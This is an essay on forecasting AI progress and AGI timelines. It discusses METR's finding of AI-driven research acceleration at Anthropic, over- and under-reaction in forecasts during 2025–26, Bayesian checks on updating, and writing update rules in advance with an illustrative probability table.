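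A signal adds most to a forecast when better models don't guarantee a better result. One example is the bank balances of two AI-run businesses that Wiblin describes. A café in Stockholm went from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and a shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three. New businesses often lose money, and rent explains much of the San Francisco loss. But the AI managers also forgot to order food and gave almost no thought to long-term strategy, at a time when benchmark scores were rising quickly. Wiblin counted AI's weakness at messy work like this as the one development of early 2026 that pointed to AGI arriving later.

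### A surprise three months after the forecast

Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that METR's assessment of Anthropic implied an AI-driven acceleration that, in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance.

AI Futures Project had deliberately become more cautious about this quantity. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because, according to AI Futures Project, he had cut his estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. By August the group felt "somewhat more confident" because it had better evidence and a better model.

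A well-calibrated forecaster will see a 4% event about once in every 25 such forecasts, so one surprise doesn't prove that a model is bad. It should still cost the model some of its weight. Each method's new weight is proportional to:

old weight × probability the method gave to what happened

Suppose a forecaster had given the model a weight of 80% and a rival view, that AI was about to speed up research sharply, 20%. Suppose also that the acceleration had a 30% chance under the rival view and a 4% chance under the model. The model's weight then falls to 35% if she is certain that METR's finding is correct, and to about 50% if she is only 70% sure.

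The forecast was narrow because it accounted only for uncertainty about the model's inputs. Varying the inputs thousands of times shows how much they matter, but every run uses the same equations, so the range of results can't show whether those equations leave something out.

Lifland and Halstead had allowed for unknown errors mainly by moving their dates later. There are good reasons to expect delays, and a forecast can miss by more on the late side, since the Automated Coder could be 40 years away but couldn't arrive 40 years early. But this surprise pointed to an earlier date. Allowing for unknown errors should widen a forecast in both directions, even if it widens the late side more.

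The authors responded partly by keeping only the runs that matched METR's finding, which gave a forecast of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs had reached that acceleration, so the remaining runs are unusual and may have reached it by combining unrealistic inputs. The authors looked for the cause of their error but reached no firm conclusion. Until they find it, February 2027 deserves less weight than the later dates from their simpler extrapolations.

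### The swings in opinion in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of changing their minds too much. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation whose podcast Wiblin hosts, describes this happening in 2025. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, were so much better at mathematics and programming that many people expected AGI within a few years. In January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was probably three to five years away.

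By autumn, opinion had moved towards later dates. Training on mathematics and code had not made models much better at booking flights or organising events. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement also seemed to come from giving them longer to think, which was expensive and hard to repeat on the same scale. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the expected arrival of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during the year.

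Wiblin set out to explain this pessimism in January 2026, just as programmers were discovering how useful the new coding agents were. By February, opinion had reversed. 80,000 Hours judged that opinion had probably swung too far towards calm in 2025 and was probably now swinging too far back.

ECI had risen much more steadily, at about the same fast rate since 2024, and GPT-5, which many people treated as a failure in 2025, was on trend. 80,000 Hours suggested that AI might have become good enough to be worth using for many jobs. Most companies have no use for a model that fails at a task 60% of the time, but one that fails 20% of the time may be worth paying for. Steady improvement can therefore lead to a sudden increase in customers, which people who judge progress by customer growth will mistake for a sudden improvement in AI.

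One argument for later dates, that longer reasoning was making AI too expensive, also turned out to be weaker than Wiblin had thought. He later reported a Redwood Research analysis that found the cost had stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge, because the models were using the longer reasoning on bigger tasks.

By July, Wiblin had brought his forecast forward by about a year because of useful agents, fast revenue growth and Anthropic's reported speed-ups. He had already expected the four-month doubling in time horizons, so he was right not to treat it as a reason to change his forecast, even though the trend was spectacular.

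A few months of data can lead forecasters to underestimate progress as well as overestimate it. Anthropic's internal capability index jumped with Claude Mythos Preview, but progress seemed to return to its old rate with the next model. Wiblin took this as evidence against a lasting acceleration, though he warned that it was only two data points two months apart. METR later concluded from data on more models that progress had sped up after all.

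Bayes' rule can be used to check whether a forecaster is overreacting to evidence. A forecast of probability p has uncertainty p(1 − p). If she updates by Bayes' rule, the squares of her changes should add up, on average, to the fall in her uncertainty. Suppose her chance of human-level AI by 2030 goes from 40% to 20% and back to 40%. The squared changes add up to 0.08, but her uncertainty starts and ends at 0.24. One such round trip may be bad luck, because the evidence can point one way and then the other, but a forecaster who makes them regularly is reacting too strongly.

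Forecasters can also react too little to new evidence. AI beat most of the near-term forecasts made by the Forecasting Research Institute's panellists between summer 2025 and spring 2026, yet 74% of the panellists changed their rating of AI's likely impact by no more than one point on a ten-point scale.

Both mistakes may explain the reaction to METR's assessment. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation rather than a possibility. He also thinks many of the revisions were overdue, because AI companies had been reporting faster progress for months. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below.

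### Writing the updates down in advance

Writing a rule before the evidence arrives makes both mistakes easier to avoid, but the rule has to be precise. Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In November, Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed it.

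Anthropic and Cotra could disagree because the answer depends heavily on the measure and the starting rate. Including other companies' models lowered METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. A better rule would specify the index, the models to include and the years to compare, and let someone outside the company decide.

Wiblin said in July that it would be a really big update for him if AI-run shops began to make a profit and compete with human managers. He gave no date or probability. A forecaster could turn this signal into a rule by choosing one shop and a deadline. She might decide to raise her probability that AI will replace 99% of remote jobs by 2032 from 30% to 45% if the San Francisco shop makes a profit in two consecutive quarters by the end of 2027, and to lower it to 24% otherwise.

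The next table does the same for a forecaster who gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. "Near" means it arrives by then, and "far" means it does not. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Result in the first half of 2027 | Chance if near | Chance if far | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An independent assessment of OpenAI finds that AI is speeding up progress by at least 1.5x | 60% | 20% | 67% | 25% |
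| The best 80% time horizon reaches 24 hours | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter reaches $40 billion | 60% | 50% | 44% | 35% |

Each row starts from 40%, so she can't add the changes. The first row applies only if someone carries out such an assessment. If OpenAI refuses access, she should not treat that as a finding of slow progress.

The whole procedure takes an afternoon to set up:

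1. Write down the event, the deadline, any conditions and today's forecast, with the weight given to each method.
2. For each signal, choose a figure, a source and a date, and estimate how likely the result is if the event is near and if it is far.
3. Check that the forecasts for success and failure, weighted by how likely each result is, average to today's forecast. In the table's first row, success has a 36% chance, and 0.36 × 67% + 0.64 × 25% comes to 40%. If the average is higher than today's forecast, today's forecast should already be higher.
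4. When a result arrives, apply the update, then estimate the remaining signals again in light of it.
5. Decide beforehand what result would cast doubt on a method itself, and reduce that method's weight if it happens.

Some important evidence will not be on the forecaster's list, just as METR's assessment was not on most people's lists in August. Before she reads others' conclusions about it, she can still write down two estimates of how likely she would have thought the result a month earlier, one assuming the event was near and one assuming it was far.
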